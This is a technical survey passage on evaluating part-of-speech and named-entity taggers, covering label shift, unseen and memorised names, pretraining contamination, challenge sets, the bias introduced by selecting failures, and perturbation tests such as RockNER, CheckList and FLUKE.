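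So taggers do worse on names they have memorised with a different type than on names they have never seen. Current taggers still have this problem. Sarkar, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *Padārtha*, built an NER test set with 18 entity types from the Sanskrit epic *Mahābhārata*. It includes 1,227 cases where a name's correct type is not its most frequent one. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model gave the right type in 31.8% of these cases and a wrong one in 32.1%, and missed the name in the rest. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, prompted without fine-tuning, was right in 59.5%.

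Some of the apparent difficulty comes from bad labels. If an annotator mislabels a familiar word, the wrong label will usually differ from the word's usual one, so the word goes into the label-shift group. "EASTERN" occurs 16 times in the CoNLL-2003 training data, always in the heading "EASTERN DIVISION", which is labelled as a name. In the test data it also occurs four times in "EASTERN CONFERENCE", which the annotators did not label as a name. Bernier-Colborne and Langlais suspect that the annotation is inconsistent. The CoNLL-2003 test set contains hundreds of wrong labels, and this group probably has far more than its share of them, so anyone using it should check its labels by hand first.

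Only 1,092 of the 46,435 test tokens have a label shift, and 16 of those are the word "Santa" in the name of a single mining company, Santa Fe. At that rate, a test set of 1,000 tokens would contain about 24 tokens with a label shift. An error rate of 27% measured on 24 tokens has a margin of error of roughly 18 points either way, even before allowing for repeated names. Bernier-Colborne and Langlais recommend collecting such words over several random splits, which gives a larger sample and limits adaptive overfitting to one test set.

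### Are new names harder in themselves?

A tagger may do worse on new names because it has not seen them, or because they are harder for anyone to tag. Names that recur across a corpus tend to belong to countries and famous people. *Contextualized Embeddings in Named-Entity Recognition* reports that names of places and miscellaneous names overlap most between training and test data, while names of people and organisations vary more. New names therefore have a different mix of types from seen names, and probably include more long and obscure ones.

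About half of the names in Sarkar and colleagues' test set do not appear in exactly the same form in the training data. The table gives some idea of how much this matters by showing recall with five broad entity types. MuRIL is an encoder for Indian languages, and Gemma is an open model from Google.

| Tagger | Seen names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| MuRIL, fine-tuned | 80.6 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | 81.8 | 25.1 |
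| Gemma, fine-tuned | 77.0 | 27.2 |
| Gemma, prompted | 59.3 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 86.3 | 67.2 |

The prompted models had no training on the labelled verses. They saw only five examples per prompt, chosen for their similarity to the verse being tagged. If the new names were no harder in themselves, these models should have done about equally well on seen and new names, but recall was lower on the new names by 19 points for Gemini and 33 for Gemma. Some of that gap may come from the five examples, which could include the name being tagged, and some from pretraining, since the epic is freely available and its main characters are famous. But a good part of it probably exists before any fine-tuning.

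The two rows for Gemma separate the effects better. Compared with prompting, fine-tuning raised recall on seen names by almost 18 points and on new names by less than one. The output formats differed, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that Gemma learned the names in the training data and little about how to recognise others. The overall score would have hidden this. (Sanskrit names change their endings with grammatical case, so some of the "new" names are familiar ones in a new form, which makes the low recall more surprising.)

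The best control is to compare how the tagger handles the same name when it has seen it in training and when it has not. Babl and colleagues' 55 training sets would allow this, because a given test name occurs in some of them and not in others, but they report only averages for seen and unseen names. Another approach is to replace the names in a sentence and leave the rest unchanged.

### Names in the pretraining data

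If a tagger is built on a pretrained encoder or language model, a name absent from the labelled training data may still have occurred thousands of times in the pretraining data, so checking the labelled data does not establish that the model has never seen it. Zhan and colleagues cite "Marcello Cuttitta", a name in a CoNLL-2003 sentence that a BERT-based tagger missed and a fine-tuned Llama model found. They attribute the difference to Llama's wider knowledge but did not check whether the name was in its pretraining data.

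People outside the company that built a model often cannot check whether it was trained on a test set. Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) point out in *NLP Evaluation in trouble* that the developers of the best models keep their training data secret, and that even public collections are slow to search. They distinguish between training on the text of a test set and training on its labels too, which is much worse. ChatGPT could reproduce parts of CoNLL-2003. A model that cannot reproduce a test set may still have been trained on it.

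Where the pretraining data is public, researchers can count how often each name appears in it. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) did this for 215 countries and territories in the data behind OLMo-2, an open language model, and found that a few of them account for a large share of the mentions. The study is about comparing entities, not tagging, but the same kind of count could be used to sort a test set's names from common to rare. With that much text, this would be more informative than dividing them into seen and unseen.

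Little direct evidence shows how much such exposure helps a tagger. *PashtoCorp* (2026) reports that further pretraining on Pashto text raised a tagger's F1 on people's names by 11 points, more than for places or organisations. It also reports that the text contained all the vocabulary of the people's names in the dataset. But the test set has only 100 sentences, and the original tagger's score on people's names had a standard deviation of 15.6 points across seeds. The extra text would also have taught the model more Pashto in general.

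Whether pretraining exposure to test names is a flaw depends on the test's purpose. *IRC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for recognising entities from contextual clues in people's reminiscences, shares no entities between its training and test sets, but does not count knowledge from pretraining as a leak, because knowledge of entities is part of the task. The same argument applies to a tagger for ordinary news, since the model will have seen most of the names in pretraining. It does not hold for a tagger that must process the names of private individuals or newly founded companies. Researchers can test such a tagger on names that first appeared after the model's training data was collected.

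A tagger that accepts any entity type a user asks for may have already seen the test types in training. Golde, Haller and colleagues (2024), in *Familiarity*, found that some of the large automatically labelled datasets used to train such taggers contain more than 80% of the entity types in benchmarks meant to test them on unseen types. The taggers generally did better on the types they had seen. In *Calibrated Typed Decisions for Entity, Relation, and Event Extraction* (2026), every type name in the 15 NER benchmarks also occurs in the system's training data, so the paper describes its results as a test of transfer to new subject areas and annotation rules, not to unseen type names.

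## Challenge sets made of known difficult sentences

Some difficulties, such as words with a label shift, are too rare to measure on a small ordinary test set. A challenge set avoids this problem because researchers choose or write its sentences to contain a known difficulty. They often score only the difficult word in each sentence.

### Why a few hundred cases are enough

Overall accuracy is an average in which each construction counts in proportion to its frequency. If a construction makes up a share s of all tokens, and a tagger's accuracy is a on the construction and b on everything else, then

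overall accuracy = s × a + (1 − s) × b

If s is 0.1%, a tagger that always mislabels the construction scores only 0.1 points lower than one that always labels it correctly and does equally well on everything else. That is slightly less than the smallest difference the Wall Street Journal test set can reliably detect.

A challenge set of 300 independent cases would measure a tagger's accuracy on the construction to within six points. It is even more useful for comparing taggers. If exactly one of two taggers is right on 30% of the cases, the formula 2.8√(d/n) gives a minimum detectable effect of about nine points. A nine-point difference on this construction changes overall accuracy by 0.009 points. Detecting that change in ordinary text, where exactly one of the two taggers is right on perhaps 2% of tokens, would take about 20 million labelled tokens, because the taggers' disagreements about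 other words add noise.

### Nouns and verbs

The best-known challenge set for part-of-speech tagging contains words that can be either nouns or verbs. In *A Challenge Set and Methods for Noun-Verb Ambiguity*, Elkahky, Webster and colleagues (2018) collected more than 30,000 naturally occurring examples. The taggers they tested were within one point of each other in accuracy on Wall Street Journal text, but ranged from 57 to 75% on the challenge set. The choice is essentially between two labels, so 57% may be little better than guessing.

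These results are compatible with the nearly equal newspaper scores if such cases are rare. If they make up less than about 5.5% of tokens, an 18-point gap on the challenge set changes overall accuracy by less than one point. Elkahky and colleagues collected only non-trivial examples, so their figures do not describe every word that can be a noun or a verb, many of which are easy to tag, such as "run" after "the".

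They then improved the strongest tagger by adding contextual word embeddings (representations of a word that depend on the sentence around it) and training data aimed at this ambiguity. Its accuracy rose from 75 to 89%, removing about half of its errors. The benefit extended beyond the challenge set to speech synthesis, where a program has to know whether "record" is a noun or a verb to pronounce it correctly. The improved tagger made 28% fewer errors in choosing between pronunciations than the best earlier learned model.

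*A Test Collection for Part-of-Speech Tagging and Word Sense Disambiguation* (Krovetz, 2026) uses words such as "train", "novel" and "lean", whose meaning changes clearly with their part of speech. The Stanford and TnT taggers got 68% right, and a recent transformer model from the spaCy library got 92%. The older taggers mainly confused nouns with verbs, whereas spaCy's errors more often involved nouns and adjectives. A test set limited to noun–verb ambiguities would now miss many of the remaining errors.

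### Collecting sentences that taggers get wrong

Another way to find difficult sentences is to run existing taggers and keep the failures. Wahde, Suvanto and Della Vedova, in *A Challenging Data Set for Evaluating Part-of-Speech Taggers* (2024), did this with example sentences from Wiktionary, the online dictionary. Wiktionary groups its examples by part of speech, so each one comes with a label for the word it illustrates. The procedure had three steps:

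1. Extract about 67,000 sentences, each with one labelled word.
2. Remove by hand any sentence whose label is wrong or debatable.
3. Keep a sentence only if at least one of four taggers (Brill, Hunpos, Stanford and Perceptron) mislabels the word.

This left 2,227 sentences. Of the labelled words, 44% are verbs, 26% are nouns and 24% are adjectives. Wahde and colleagues also tested Flair, which had not been used in the selection.

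A follow-up by Suvanto, Wahde and Della Vedova (2025), *Part-of-Speech Taggers Make Errors on Unambiguous Sentences*, introduced a second set of sentences that are easy for people to label, but at least one standard tagger makes exactly one error on each. Suvanto's *Part-of-speech taggers' performance reduces on novel data sets* reports accuracies on both sets and on the Brown corpus, a collection of American English from 1961.

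| Tagger | Brown corpus | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brill | 96.6% | 47.3% | 51.6% |
| Hunpos | 91.9% | 48.2% | 52.1% |
| Perceptron | 91.7% | 56.1% | 48.1% |
| Stanford | 94.0% | 67.3% | 83.6% |
| Flair | 94.9% | 86.8% | 94.6% |

(The Brill score on Brown is too flattering, because half of that corpus was its training data. The other four taggers learned from the Wall Street Journal corpus, so Brown is a fairer baseline for them than the random treebank samples that Wahde and colleagues also used.)

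Many of the errors are obvious. Flair labelled "bus" as a noun in a sentence about someone hired "to bus tables". In "The glue sets in five minutes", a tagger took "sets" for a noun, which left the sentence without a verb. About a third of the sentences where a tagger mistook a verb for a noun ended up with no verb. Other errors involved new words such as "botting", or new uses of old ones, such as "text" as a verb.

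Some failures probably come from the labels. No tagger got any of the 16 conjunctions right, and Wahde and colleagues suggest that the training data lacked such uses. But the Penn Treebank gives conjunctions such as "although" the same tag as prepositions, and the standard conversion to the broader categories used here labels both as prepositions. If the 16 are conjunctions of this type, no tagger trained on the treebank could have got them right. These 16 words are less than 1% of the set, so they barely affect the scores.

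Suvanto and colleagues also used the second set to generate correction rules. One rule changes a noun tag to a verb tag when the word follows a pronoun and an adverb at the start of a sentence, as in "She then helloes me back". On part of the first set, the rules raised Brill's accuracy from 46.5% to 50.4%, but Flair's only from 88.5% to 88.8%. The researchers attribute the small gains to the small amount of training data. Elkahky and colleagues achieved a much larger gain by retraining a tagger with a better representation of context, which can use more than a few neighbouring labels.

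### The effect of selecting failures

Wahde and colleagues acknowledge that the four taggers used to select sentences for the first set are bound to score badly on it. The selection also lowers Flair's score, because sentences that confuse one tagger tend to confuse others, and the last step removed every sentence that all four taggers got right. The same filter would have lowered Flair's score on the Wall Street Journal test set. Wahde and colleagues nevertheless present Flair's 86.8% as a true out-of-sample result, and Suvanto calls it "a true drop in performance".

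How much the filter exaggerates an error rate depends on how many sentences it removes. The Stanford tagger failed on about 728 of the 2,227 sentences, or 33%. If all 67,000 original sentences had reached the last step, those failures would have been 1.1% of them, or 3.6% if only 20,000 had. Wahde and colleagues do not report how many did, so the error rate before filtering is unknown.

The filter also favours taggers that were not used to apply it. If five equally good taggers each mislabel 5% of sentences, independently of one another, then keeping the sentences that at least one of the first four gets wrong retains 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%, of the total. The retained sentences include all the errors of those four, so each has an error rate of 0.05/0.185, or 27%, on them. The fifth tagger's error rate is still 5%, so it appears to be 22 points better than the others when it is no better. Real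 taggers share many of their errors, which makes the bias smaller but does not reverse it.

Flair made about 434 fewer errors than Stanford on the first set. Its lead on the whole collection would disappear if it had made about 434 errors on the discarded sentences, where Stanford by definition made none. Nobody reported how many Flair made there. Flair may well be better, but the filtered set cannot establish by how much.

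Comparisons among the four taggers used to select the sentences are valid. The filter keeps every sentence that any of them gets wrong, so the counts b and c in McNemar's test are the same as before filtering. Stanford made about 250 fewer errors than Perceptron. McNemar's statistic is at least 36 however their errors overlap, so Stanford's lead on these Wiktionary sentences is statistically significant.

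Selecting sentences by a linguistic criterion, without looking at any tagger's output, avoids giving any tagger an advantage. For example, a researcher could take every sentence in which "to" comes before a word that a dictionary lists as both noun and verb, and label all of them or a random sample. The measured error rate would then apply to a clearly defined class of sentences. Researchers may still choose a criterion because they have seen taggers fail on it, which affects which difficulty they study but does not bias the error rate for that class.

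The price is that many of the sampled cases will be easy. If labelling is expensive, researchers can still use taggers to find the hard ones, provided that they also sample the rest. Suppose that a group of older taggers disagree on 10% of the cases that meet the criterion. If a new tagger is wrong on 40% of a random sample of those, and on 1% of a random sample of the others, its estimated error rate for the whole class is

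0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 1% = 4.9%

Reporting only the 40% would exaggerate the error rate eightfold.

### Headlines drawn at random

English headlines often omit articles and forms of "be", and use "to" for the future, as in "Centrelink to review procedures". In *Cross-Register Projection for Headline Part of Speech Tagging*, Benton, Li and Malioutov (2021) selected headlines whose words all occur in the same order in the article's first sentence, then took a random sample of 5,248 of them.

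A BERT tagger trained on web text tagged 95.40% of tokens correctly in other web text and 92.08% in headlines. It tagged only 61% of the headlines entirely correctly, although they average just seven tokens. It tagged "Centrelink" as a verb because "to" followed it, and tagged "Kojima" as an auxiliary verb in "Hideo Kojima working on a new game".

Headlines differ from web text in subject as well as grammar, but the selection criterion allowed a closer comparison. Benton and colleagues ran the same tagger on the first sentence of each article and copied its labels to the matching words in the headline, which gave 94.00% accuracy. The words were the same in both cases, so the way headlines are written probably explains most of the 1.9-point difference. The tagger also scored 94.34% on ordinary news text, which suggests that the move from web text to news accounts for about one point of the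 original drop.

The criterion might have made the sample unusual, since most headlines are not shortened versions of the first sentence. Benton and colleagues checked this with 500 other headlines, some from the *New York Times*, that did not have to meet the criterion. The tagger scored 91.88% on these, almost the same as before.

Some of the labels may be wrong, because the annotators started from the output of another tagger, trained on web text, and may have accepted some of its mistakes. Three people checked each headline, and the researchers reviewed the 1,534 headlines on which the three disagreed. In a check of 200 unanimous headlines, 97% needed no correction. The remaining label errors are therefore probably few compared with the tested tagger's 7.9% error rate.

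Copying labels from first sentences to headlines also produced a large training set without hand annotation. Adding 31,213 of these headlines to the web text reduced the BERT tagger's errors on the challenge set by 23%. Training on only the 3,149 hand-labelled headlines worked about as well as training on only the automatically labelled ones, so hand-labelling a modest amount of the target kind of text can be worthwhile.

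The paper's test of a program that extracts facts from headlines also has selection bias. It used 100 headlines chosen because the original and improved taggers' labels led to different extractions. On these headlines, the program's precision was 29.8% with the original tagger's labels and 56.9% with the improved tagger's. The improvement would be smaller over all headlines, since many presumably gave the same result with both taggers.

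### Names in templates

Researchers can also generate sentences by inserting words into fixed patterns. In the master's thesis *Evaluating Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition through Robustness Testing*, Mathews (2025) used 28 templates, such as "{name} left early today.", to test whether taggers recognise people's names from different parts of the world. The test set had 1,000 sentences for each of six regions. The four taggers were BERT models trained on CoNLL-2003 or OntoNotes, with or without access to capital letters.

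Most of the taggers found more than 95% of Asian, European and South American names but did worse on names from North America and Oceania. The missed North American names included "Mark", "Will" and "Hope", which are also ordinary words. Mathews therefore built another set from common American names that also appear as nouns in WordNet, a lexical database.

The results do not clearly support the idea that the earlier errors occurred because some names are also ordinary words. The new set contains only such names, so it should have been harder if this overlap were the cause. Yet the CoNLL-2003 tagger with access to capitals found 94% of the names in the new set, compared with 91% of the North American names. Mathews describes a drop for all the taggers, but this tagger did worse only in comparison with the easiest regions, not with North America, the region that prompted the test. A better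 control would put "Mark" and an equally common name with no other meaning into the same templates.

The set also measures only recall. Every sentence contains a person, so a tagger that marked every capitalised "Will" as a person would do very well. The set would need sentences such as "Will the report be ready?" to catch that mistake.

With 28 templates and 1,000 sentences, each template occurs about 36 times. If results for sentences from the same template have a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 2.75, and the 1,000 sentences are about as informative as 360 independent ones. Adding more names would not help much, because they would not add new contexts.

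Mathews used single training runs for some later tests because different seeds had given similar labels on ordinary test data. That inference is risky, and researchers need to check stability across seeds on the challenge set itself. Mathews also describes an experiment by McCoy and colleagues in which 100 BERT models scored about the same on ordinary data but very differently on a challenge set for another language task.

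### Natural, written and templated sentences

The choice of sentences involves a trade-off between realism, control and cost.

| Sentences | Realism | Control | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found in existing text | High, since people wrote them for other purposes | Low, since topic, length and wording all vary | Searching, and labelling by several people |
| Written for the test | Depends on the writer, who may favour short, clear examples | High if the writer makes matched pairs | Time for every sentence |
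| Made from templates | Low, since a few patterns recur | High, since only the inserted word changes | Low once the templates and word lists exist |

Sentences found in real text are the best evidence that a failure matters in practice, but only a random sample of them can show how often it happens. Sentences built from templates are better for isolating a cause, but a tagger's failures on them may be rare in real text. Wiktionary's examples are a mixture of quotations and sentences its editors wrote to illustrate a meaning.

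Changing one word in an existing sentence also gives some control. Flair labelled "lit" as a noun in "He walked down the lit corridor". When Wahde and colleagues replaced "lit" with "dark", Flair correctly labelled the new word as an adjective. The surrounding words were the same, so the error must have depended partly on "lit".

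## Editing sentences and checking whether the labels hold

A perturbation test is a stress test that edits existing sentences in ways that have a known effect on the correct labels. Wahde and colleagues ran a small one when they replaced "lit" with "dark"; larger tests edit thousands of sentences. Most of each sentence stays the same, so a change in the tagger's output must come from the edit (or from chance, if a prompted language model does the tagging). Whether that change is a mistake depends on how the edit affected the correct labels.

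### What an edit does to the correct labels

An edit can leave the correct labels alone, change them in a predictable way, or make them uncertain. CheckList, a testing method by Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, has a type of test for each of the first two cases, and one that involves no editing:

- A minimum functionality test uses short, simple examples with obvious answers. Mathews's template sentences, such as "{name} left early today.", are of this kind.
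- An invariance test makes an edit that should not affect the output, and counts any change in the output as a failure.
- A directional expectation test makes an edit that should change the output in a known way.

Ribeiro and colleagues applied the method to programs other than taggers, including some that classify a text as positive or negative. In tweets to airlines, replacing one place name with another changed the prediction of Google's commercial program in 20.8% of cases, and swapping two neighbouring letters changed it in 10.2%. Adding a negative phrase such as "You are lame." made the prediction noticeably more positive in 34.6% of cases.

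Invariance tests need no hand-labelled text, because the tester only compares two outputs. But a tagger can pass by making the same mistake in both.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) concentrated on edits that change the correct answer. A contrast set is a group of slightly edited versions of one test example, usually with a different correct answer from the original. A program is consistent on the set only if it gets the original and every edited version right. Experts wrote the edits without looking at any program's output, so that the sets would not be biased towards one program's weaknesses.

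Of their ten tasks, parsing is the closest to tagging. The parsing test has 150 pairs of sentences in which a phrase could attach to either a verb or a noun. For example, the "with" phrase attaches to "talks" in "They demanded talks with local US commanders", but to "demanded" in "They demanded talks with great urgency". The parser attached the phrase correctly in 64.7% of the original sentences and 46.0% of the edited ones, but got both right in only 17.3% of pairs, less than the 25% expected from random guessing.

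If each sentence has one attachment decision with two candidates, the parser was right on exactly one sentence in (64.7 − 17.3) + (46.0 − 17.3) = 76.1% of pairs. The correct answers within a pair differ, so in those pairs it must have chosen the same attachment both times. Its choice apparently depended mostly on the words before the phrase and little on the phrase itself. Neither the two separate accuracies nor the 95.7% that this kind of parser scores on the Penn Treebank would have shown this.

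The edited sentences might also be harder for people. Gardner and colleagues checked this on four of the other tasks, but not on parsing, and found that people scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited versions. They also warn that a contrast set can reveal a fault in a program but cannot show that it has none, because nobody can write every possible edit.

### Keeping labels and words together

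A tagger labels every token, whereas a sentiment classifier gives one label to a whole text. If an edit adds, splits or removes tokens, the old labels can end up attached to the wrong words. An edit can also change the correct label of a word it leaves unchanged. The table shows several edits to one sentence.

| Edit | Sentence | Correct parts of speech | Correct entity labels |
|---|---|---|---|
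| None | Ekeus plans talks in Baghdad . | "plans" is a verb, "talks" a plural noun | Ekeus is a person, Baghdad a place |
| Name swap | Ekeus plans talks in Oslo . | Same | Same |
| Swap for a longer name | Ekeus plans talks in New Delhi . | One more proper noun | The place now covers two tokens |
| Lower-casing | ekeus plans talks in baghdad . | Same | Same |
| Typo (swapped letters) | Ekeus plans tlaks in Baghdad . | Same | Same |
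| Typo (missing letter) | Ekeus plans talk in Baghdad . | Uncertain for "talk" | Same |
| Typo (missing space) | Ekeus plans talks inBaghdad . | Uncertain for "inBaghdad" | Uncertain for "inBaghdad" |
| Noun to verb | Ekeus often talks in Baghdad . | "often" is an adverb, "talks" a verb | Same |

In the last row, replacing "plans" with "often" turns "talks" from a noun into a verb. The two versions form a contrast set, and a tagger that labels "talks" correctly in both must have used the context. For NER the same edit is an invariance test, because the names and their labels stay the same.

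A tester needs rules for labelling typos before starting. If a writer types "talk" for "talks", an annotator could label it as the plural noun the writer intended or as the singular noun on the page. "inBaghdad" combines a preposition with a place name, so no single label is right.

Swapping in a longer name causes a more mechanical problem. In the BIO scheme, the six original labels are B-PER, O, O, O, B-LOC, O. If a program copies them in order onto the seven tokens of the New Delhi sentence, "Delhi" gets O and the full stop gets nothing. A tagger that marks "New Delhi" correctly would then lose credit for the name. It is safer to track names by their position in the text:

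1. Record where each name starts and ends, counted in characters, along with its type.
2. Make the edit, and shift the position of every later name by the change in length. "New Delhi" is two characters longer than "Baghdad", so later names move by two.
3. Split the edited text into tokens with the same program that the corpus used.
4. Label each token according to the name that covers it, and have a person check any token that lies only partly inside a name.

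Part-of-speech tagging needs one more step, because new words need labels of their own and may change those of their neighbours.

### Swapping in names that taggers get wrong

In *RockNER*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2021) found the largest drops by editing the OntoNotes test set in two ways. To swap names, they used a program to link each name to its entry in Wikidata, a public database, and looked up its specific class, such as "big city". They then replaced the name with another from the same class, so "Beijing" might become "Bari". They created new names for people by combining first, middle and last names at random. In all, they replaced 93% of the names.

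To change the context, they hid up to three nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs in a sentence and filled each gap with a word that BERT ranked between 100th and 200th. These words were meant to be unusual but still grammatical. The table gives F1 for six taggers.

| Tagger | Original | Names swapped | Context changed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with CRF | 84.6 | 40.5 | 77.3 | 32.4 |
| spaCy | 87.3 | 43.9 | 81.8 | 40.1 |
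| Stanza | 87.9 | 56.1 | 83.0 | 51.7 |
| BERT with CRF | 90.6 | 59.2 | 85.8 | 54.6 |
| Flair | 90.7 | 59.6 | 86.1 | 55.3 |
| RoBERTa with CRF | 92.4 | 63.4 | 87.2 | 58.5 |

These drops exaggerate the error rate on ordinary new names, because Lin and colleagues kept only replacement names that the taggers got wrong when given each name without a sentence. The filter on the Wiktionary sentences exaggerated the typical error rate in the same way. The test is still a reasonable way to find out whether context helps taggers with names whose form misleads them.

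For the context edits, they also chose from several edited versions of a sentence, keeping those that lowered the LSTM tagger's score. That tagger lost the most from the context edits, 7.3 points compared with 4.6 to 5.5 for the others, so its extra loss may come from the selection.

Name swaps had a larger effect than context edits, and Lin and colleagues concluded that taggers memorise names and make little use of context. But the name swaps replaced nearly every name with a misleading one, while the context edits changed only about 10% of all tokens. Even taggers that rely heavily on context might show only a small effect from so few changes to it.

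Their error analysis gives two sets of percentages for RoBERTa, labelled as the original and edited test sets. The first set matches whole-number counts out of 494, the number of names the procedure left unchanged, so the comparison is probably between unchanged and swapped names in the edited text. RoBERTa gave the right boundaries but the wrong type to 4.5% of the unchanged names and 14.3% of the swapped ones. It completely missed 7.1% of the unchanged names and 10.8% of the swapped ones. A boundary was off by one token in 0.2% of the unchanged names and 6.5% of the swapped ones. Long or unusual replacements probably explain many of these boundary errors.

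Adding training sentences with each name's letters replaced by random ones raised RoBERTa's F1 on the swapped names only slightly, from 63.4 to 66.3.

### Six edited versions of one test set

Vajjala and Balasubramaniam edited the same corpus without selecting for names that taggers failed on. They made six versions of the OntoNotes test set, each with replacements for one entity type. One version replaced every person's name with "Dodo". The others used names from Faker, a program that generates fake personal data for different countries. The table shows F1 for the replaced entity type.

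| Replacement | Stanza | spaCy | SparkNLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: none | 93.29 | 93.51 | 93.11 |
| People: "Dodo" | 93.00 | 91.51 | 82.98 |
| People: US names | 88.18 | 92.13 | 90.48 |
| People: Indian names | 90.35 | 90.84 | 91.22 |
| People: Indian women's names | 90.15 | 91.37 | 90.26 |
| People: Thai women's names | 80.75 | 83.64 | 80.61 |
| Places: none | 95.20 | 95.61 | 95.61 |
| Places: Irish names | 68.37 | 73.47 | 68.84 |

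Thai names lowered the score on people by 10 to 13 points, but F1 across all entity types fell by only 2.4 to 3.4 points. The overall score alone would therefore understate the problem for users whose text contains many Thai names.

The name "Dodo" gives no useful information, so the "Dodo" test seems to isolate the use of context. Stanza lost almost nothing on it, so it can evidently find people from context and capital letters in most of these sentences. SparkNLP lost 10 points, compared with only two to three on US and Indian names. It may rely less on context than Stanza, or it may have learned something misleading about the word "Dodo". The test cannot distinguish these explanations because it uses one word in every sentence, but a test with several invented names would.

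Foreign names were not always harder. Stanza did worse on US names than on Indian ones, possibly because common American names include ordinary words such as "Mark" and "Hope", as in Mathews's templates. Each version used one random draw of names, so a gap of two points may also be due to the draw.

The loss on places is much larger, at 22 to 27 points. Vajjala and Balasubramaniam suggest that taggers memorise places more, because 76% of the words in the test set's place names also occur in the training data, compared with 61% for people. That is plausible, but the edit itself may also account for some of the loss. To keep the number of tokens the same, they replaced each word after the first in a longer place name with a place-name ending. A two-word country name could therefore become an Irish town followed by a stray suffix, a name that no real place has. Scoring one-word and longer places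 separately would show how much of the loss comes from these unreal names.

Even so, the overall F1 fell by only 6.6 to 8.0 points when Vajjala and Balasubramaniam replaced the place names, whereas Lin and colleagues' name swaps lowered Stanza's score by 32 points and spaCy's by 43. The filter for misleading names probably explains part of the difference. Lin and colleagues also replaced organisations and other types of name that Vajjala and Balasubramaniam left unchanged.

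### English, German and Hindi

Srinivasan and Vajjala (2023), in *A Multilingual Evaluation of NER Robustness to Adversarial Inputs*, used simpler edits that also work in other languages. They shuffled names of the same type within the test set, replaced the names of people and places with ones from Faker, or had a language model replace up to three words outside the names. They also combined shuffling with word replacement. For English only, they paraphrased about 500 sentences per dataset with Quillbot, a commercial program. The table shows F1 for fine-tuned encoders on four of their six datasets. WNUT17 consists of social media text, and the Hindi data comes from MultiCoNER, which contains Wikipedia text, questions and web searches.

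| Edit | English, CoNLL-2003 | English, WNUT17 | German, CoNLL-2003 | Hindi, MultiCoNER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 60 | 83 | 62 |
| Names shuffled | 87 | 63 | 80 | 55 |
| Names from Faker | 84 | 64 | 81 | 61 |
| Other words replaced | 84 | 58 | 78 | 52 |
| Names shuffled and other words replaced | 82 | 53 | 75 | 48 |
| Paraphrase | 80 | 65 | – | – |

Here the context edits did at least as much damage as the name edits, the reverse of Lin and colleagues' result. The difference probably lies in the edits, since shuffling uses names already in the test set rather than names chosen because taggers got them wrong. Which kind of edit does more damage depends on how severe each one is, so neither study can settle whether taggers rely more on names or on context.

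On WNUT17, three of the five edits raised the score. Many names in WNUT17 are rare by design, so ordinary names from Faker may be easier to tag. That cannot explain the gain from shuffling, which puts the same names in different places. The shuffling gain may be due to chance.

The paraphrased test sets are also smaller than the originals. Quillbot sometimes changed a name, for example from "United States" to "U.S.", or split the text into tokens differently. Srinivasan and Vajjala discarded a sentence when a program could not match the old labels to the new tokens, which left 373 to 399 sentences per dataset. Their table compares the score on these sentences with the score on the whole original test set, and they acknowledge that the difference in size makes the comparison indirect. The original versions of the same sentences would be a better baseline, because the sentences they kept may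 already have been easier or harder than average.

On English news, the combined edit lowered F1 by 9 points under the usual scoring, but by only 3 when a name with the right boundaries counted as correct whatever its type. Most of the drop therefore came from wrong types.

### Training on edited test sentences

Srinivasan and Vajjala then tried to repair the taggers with edited data. They used 60% of the sentences with combined edits for training and 40% for testing. They trained the existing tagger further on the edited sentences alone, and separately trained a new tagger on the original training data plus the edited sentences. The scores are averages over ten seeds.

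| Language and test text | Before | Further training | New tagger |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, original | 91 | 90 | 90 |
| English, edited | 82 | 87 | 87 |
| German, original | 83 | 84 | 89 |
| German, edited | 75 | 81 | 85 |
| Hindi, original | 62 | 64 | 70 |
| Hindi, edited | 48 | 55 | 58 |

The edited training sentences came from the test set, so the scores on the original text are no longer a fair test. Shuffling moves names around without removing them, so the taggers trained on names from the original test set with their correct labels, and on most of the wording of the test sentences. The gains look especially impressive in German and Hindi, where the new tagger also improved on the original text, but its improvements on that text may be partly or wholly memorisation.

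The remaining 40% of the edited sentences are not independent either, because their names come from the same shuffled pool. To test whether training on edited text makes a tagger more reliable, researchers would have to edit the training data, keep the test data out of it, and draw the new names for the training and test data from separate lists.

### Edits written by a language model and checked by people

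Word lists and shuffling allow only a few kinds of edit. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write 17 kinds, from spelling mistakes and added negation to a rewrite in Singaporean English, with about 100 edited sentences of each kind for each task. The NER sentences came from Few-NERD, a corpus of Wikipedia text with eight entity types.

A program discarded sentences that had changed more than expected. Paid annotators then checked the rest in two rounds, with four people per sentence:

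1. They judged whether the edit was of the requested kind and whether the result was fluent.
2. They labelled the edited sentence without seeing the original labels. The researchers dropped sentences whose labels people could not decide.

The first check was necessary. Annotators accepted 93% of the changes to a casual style, but only 59% of the edits that swapped two entities and 50% of those that replaced a simple word with one containing a prefix or suffix.

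To measure instability, Otmakhova and colleagues compared the F1 of each edited sentence, m, with that of its original, o, and averaged the size of the change over N sentences:

U = (100/N) × Σ|m − o|

The table shows U for a fine-tuned BERT and four prompted language models, with no examples in the prompt.

| Edit | BERT | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names and cultural items from other regions | 25.1 | 22.3 | 27.0 | 22.0 | 27.8 |
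| Capitalisation | 0.9 | 11.3 | 15.3 | 9.1 | 13.6 |
| Two entities swapped | 8.0 | 8.3 | 5.3 | 10.8 | 12.4 |
| Punctuation | 6.5 | 7.1 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 15.0 |
| Spelling | 4.3 | 6.6 | 3.9 | 7.3 | 11.4 |
| Negation | 4.8 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 10.5 | 15.2 |

The regional names caused by far the largest changes, in both fine-tuned and prompted models. Otmakhova and colleagues report that in most cases the new names were easier for the models. U does not show this, because a rise from 0.5 to 1 changes U by the same amount as a fall from 1 to 0.5. To find out whether an edit does harm, a tester needs the average of m − o, with its sign.

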